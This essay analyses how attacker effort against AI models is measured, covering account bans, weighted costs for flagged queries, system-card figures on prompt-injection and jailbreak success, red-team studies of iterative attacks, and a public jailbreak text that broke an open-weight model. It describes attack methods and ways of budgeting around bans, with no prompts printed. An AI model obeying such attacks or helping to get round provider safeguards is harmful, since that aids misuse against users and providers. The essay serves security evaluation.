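A provider can also respond without banning the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Such refusals lower *s* during the attack. If *s* fell from 0.02 to 0.002 after the tenth call, the chance of success within 100 calls would be 32% instead of 87%, even if the attacker kept the account.

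A provider can't ban accounts too aggressively without also banning innocent users. If a harmless call has a 0.01% chance of triggering a ban, about 10% of customers who make 1,000 calls will lose their accounts. Outsiders can't easily measure *d* for a real service, since each measurement may get an account banned. OpenAI suspended Limbach and colleagues during their jailbreak research, so such bans do happen, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often.

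### Unequal query costs

The ban model gives every call the same risk. Research on image classifiers drops that assumption. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, consider someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a social network's filter by uploading altered versions. They give a flagged upload a cost of *c* and any other upload a cost of 1:

total cost = *c* × flagged queries + other queries

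Their example is the social network X, where an account can post 2,400 times a day but faces suspension after roughly five to ten violations. Standard attacks get about half of their queries flagged, so an account with a limit of ten violations would last about 20 posts, less than 1% of the daily allowance.

A query budget should also count unflagged queries. Some earlier attacks ignored them and made around a million for every hundred flagged queries. At 2,400 posts a day, one account would need more than a year to make a million posts. Salmani and colleagues designed their attacks around the actual cost ratio between flagged and unflagged queries, and improved on existing methods by up to 40% in some settings.

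The same accounting can change the ranking of two attacks on a language model. Suppose one attack makes 30 calls, of which the provider flags 3, and another makes 12, of which it flags 9. If all calls count equally, the second attack has the lower total. If a flagged call counts as ten ordinary calls, the totals are 57 and 93, and the first attack has the lower total. The two are equal when a flagged call counts as *c* = 4 ordinary calls.

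An attacker can set *c* from the risk of a ban. If each flagged call has a 2% chance of losing an account worth 1,000 ordinary calls to the attacker, *c* is 1 + 0.02 × 1,000, or 21. In the image experiments, the attacker can tell from the classifier's decision whether a query was flagged. A chatbot user sees only whether the model refused. A refusal does not necessarily count against the account, and a reviewer may later flag a call that the model answered. Outside testers can therefore report refusals, but only the provider can report how many calls were flagged.

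### Attempts, calls and hours in developers' reports

Developers state attackers' effort in several units. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, contains at least four. (Fable 5.1 is the general release of a model that vetted customers can use with fewer safeguards under the name Mythos 5.1.)

For prompt injection, the card gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The company Gray Swan ran the test, with 1,804 attacks saved from public competitions and 37 scenarios:

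| Target model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Each attempt uses an attack written earlier for other targets, so the test is a fixed suite and does not measure how well an attacker who revises would do. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on many models, so they are stronger than a random selection.

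The figures for Fable 5.1 rest on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. If the runs are treated as independent, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.02% and 0.16% per run. Fable 5.1 clearly did better than Opus 5 on this test, but the attack success rate against it after 15 attempts could easily be half or twice the published 1.0%.

The tested system also used more than one model. When a classifier detects a risky cyber or biology request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer in place of Fable 5.1. This happened in 23% of all runs and about half of the coding runs. The success rate was about the same whichever model answered.

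In another test, an attacker model could make up to 400 calls to the protected Fable 5.1 to achieve one concrete goal, such as encrypting the files in a test directory. The attacker learned when a safeguard had blocked it and could return to an earlier point in the conversation. An automatic check then determined whether it had succeeded. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5. The limit of 400 calls is high by the standards of published jailbreak tests, and the attacker could not be banned for any of its calls.

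The card reports human effort in hours and requests. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. That averages about one request every 41 seconds, so the testers probably used programs to send many of them. They found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

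The testers did report 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed these and found that one was a permitted repair of a flaw. The other ten consisted of separate requests that its policy allows, and in four of them the testers ended up with a working attack after a weaker model had supplied the decisive steps. The number of successes in 74 hours is therefore four if help from a second model counts and zero otherwise. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well unaided, but confirming this would require testing the weaker model alone.

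A second company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker obtained useful information on 2 of 200 questions, or 1%. Each question may have taken many calls, so this rate isn't comparable with the 1.0% for prompt injection.

OpenAI reports that in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker. Like any rate per attempt, these percentages also don't show what a persistent attacker would achieve.

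According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that prompt injection against an agent that controls a screen succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. If every attempt on the screen-control agent had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have reached 98% after 20 attempts, so some cases must have been far more resistant than others.

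### Who risks the ban in a prompt injection

Banning an account after a jailbreak would punish the attacker, who is the customer, but banning one after a prompt injection would punish the victim, whose account the attack used.

Attempts can also run in parallel. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that reads it has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying, there is a 63% chance that at least one will obey. A per-attempt success rate that looks negligible for one user may therefore matter to a provider with millions of users. But the provider also has more chances to notice a text that reaches many agents. Anthropic says that repeated attempts make detection more likely, though its card does not give a probability.

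### Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 under four kinds of attack

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, subtitled *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, first appeared in June 2026. Besides TAP and the six fixed disguises, Franco tested PAIR and a single persuasive rewriting of each request:

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
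| TAP | 667 of 7,826 (8.5%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.0%) |
| PAIR | 333 of 4,346 (7.7%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.7%) |
| Persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.0%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.4%) |
| Fixed disguises | 80 of 46,956 (0.2%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) |

Each "attempt" in these totals is a complete run of an attack on one request. A run of PAIR could include up to 96 calls to the target model. PAIR covered only some of the requests, and a different subset for each model, so its two rates are only roughly comparable.

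The iterative attacks, TAP and PAIR, account for 76% of the successes against Opus 4.8 and 92% of those against Fable 5, although they also had far more calls. The study gives 94% and 97%, but those figures include persuasive rewriting, which doesn't use the target's responses.

They also tended to succeed early. Just over half of TAP's successes against Fable 5 (247 of 477) came in the first of three steps. This share is approximate because the total doesn't match the 393 in the table. If the first step is the first layer of TAP's tree, the attacker model had not yet seen any response from the target. In that case, learning from refusals can explain less than half of TAP's successes. Early success also means that a suspension after several dozen suspicious calls would come too late to stop much of the harm.

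The rates depend heavily on the judges. The June version used three, one of which confirmed at least 99% of the apparent successes it saw, before Franco switched to the panel of five. For TAP and persuasion together, the share of successful runs varies with the number of votes required:

| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Four of five | 5.8% | 2.7% |
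| All five | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Fable 5 is more resistant under every rule, but the rates are uncertain. The strictest judge accepted 20% of cases, while the other four accepted between 58% and 67%, so a unanimous verdict depends mostly on that judge. The judges also saw only responses a first scorer had marked as harmful, so they could not restore any successes it had missed.

Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under TAP comes largely from declining to reply. Fable 5 returned some text in 56% of the TAP and persuasion runs, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the runs that drew a response, TAP succeeded on 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. However, the two models replied to different prompts, and the ones that Fable 5 answered may have been milder. An operator who wants to know how often attackers get through should use the rate over all runs, since a blocked prompt is a failed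 attack.

Franco did not reproduce the system prompts, output filters or monitoring of a finished product, which can make a large difference. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests in seven languages, without using any attack. The model gave harmful responses to 5.3% of them through the API with no system prompt, but to only 0.5% on the claude.ai website, where it has safety instructions. The figures for Fable 5 were 3.1% and 0.5%, so the newer model did somewhat worse through the API and the same on the website.

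This may be relevant to the revised study's finding that Fable 5.1 resists persuasion much less well than Fable 5. Franco tested both models through a programming interface, and the difference might be smaller on the website. He also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which could explain some of the difference.

Franco ran out of credit and abandoned the PAIR test of Fable 5.1 because of its cost. The full test allowed up to 96 calls for each of 7,826 requests, so it could have needed about 750,000 calls. These would have cost about $21,000 at 2.8 cents each. An attacker interested in only one of those requests, however, would have paid at most $2.69.

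### When one unchanging text is enough

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, needed none of this effort. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested it for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. When they asked directly, the model refused every request. They then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's own service:

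| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Public text written for the previous model | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| Second attack | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| Third attack | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

The first attack used a text that had circulated on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged. The other two needed more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window gives. Struppek and colleagues report neither the number of requests nor how they judged the answers, so the difference between 99.6% and 100% means little. But the change from no successes to nearly complete success is too large for such details to matter much.

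An adaptive attack could not have improved on this result. The model refused every direct request, which shows that a test without known jailbreaks can be misleading. A short fixed suite containing the public jailbreak text would have revealed the weakness immediately.

Account bans offer no protection in such a case. When *s* is 1, the formula for success before a ban gives 1 whatever *d* is, because the attacker has the answer after the first call. Even if *s* is 0.996 and each call carries a 10% chance of a ban, the attacker succeeds 99.96% of the time. Someone who runs a downloaded copy has no account to ban. DeepSeek can't repair those copies either, so a text that works on them will keep working.

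Safeguards can also permit the help an attacker wants. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found, in an evaluation published by the US standards agency NIST, that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, allow it to help agents develop software exploits. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models at this work, so its weaker ability limits the harm, rather than its safeguards.

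Timm and colleagues' estimates of the dollar cost of universal jailbreaks leave out the risk of a ban, which could matter a great deal to an attacker searching for such a jailbreak. If each request carried a 1% chance of a ban, an account would have only a 36% chance of surviving the roughly 103 requests needed to confirm one combination of techniques.

But a provider's bans protect only its own service. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of those prices, points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so the safety of all the available models depends heavily on the weakest. Finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks alone cost an estimated $24 on Grok 4.5.
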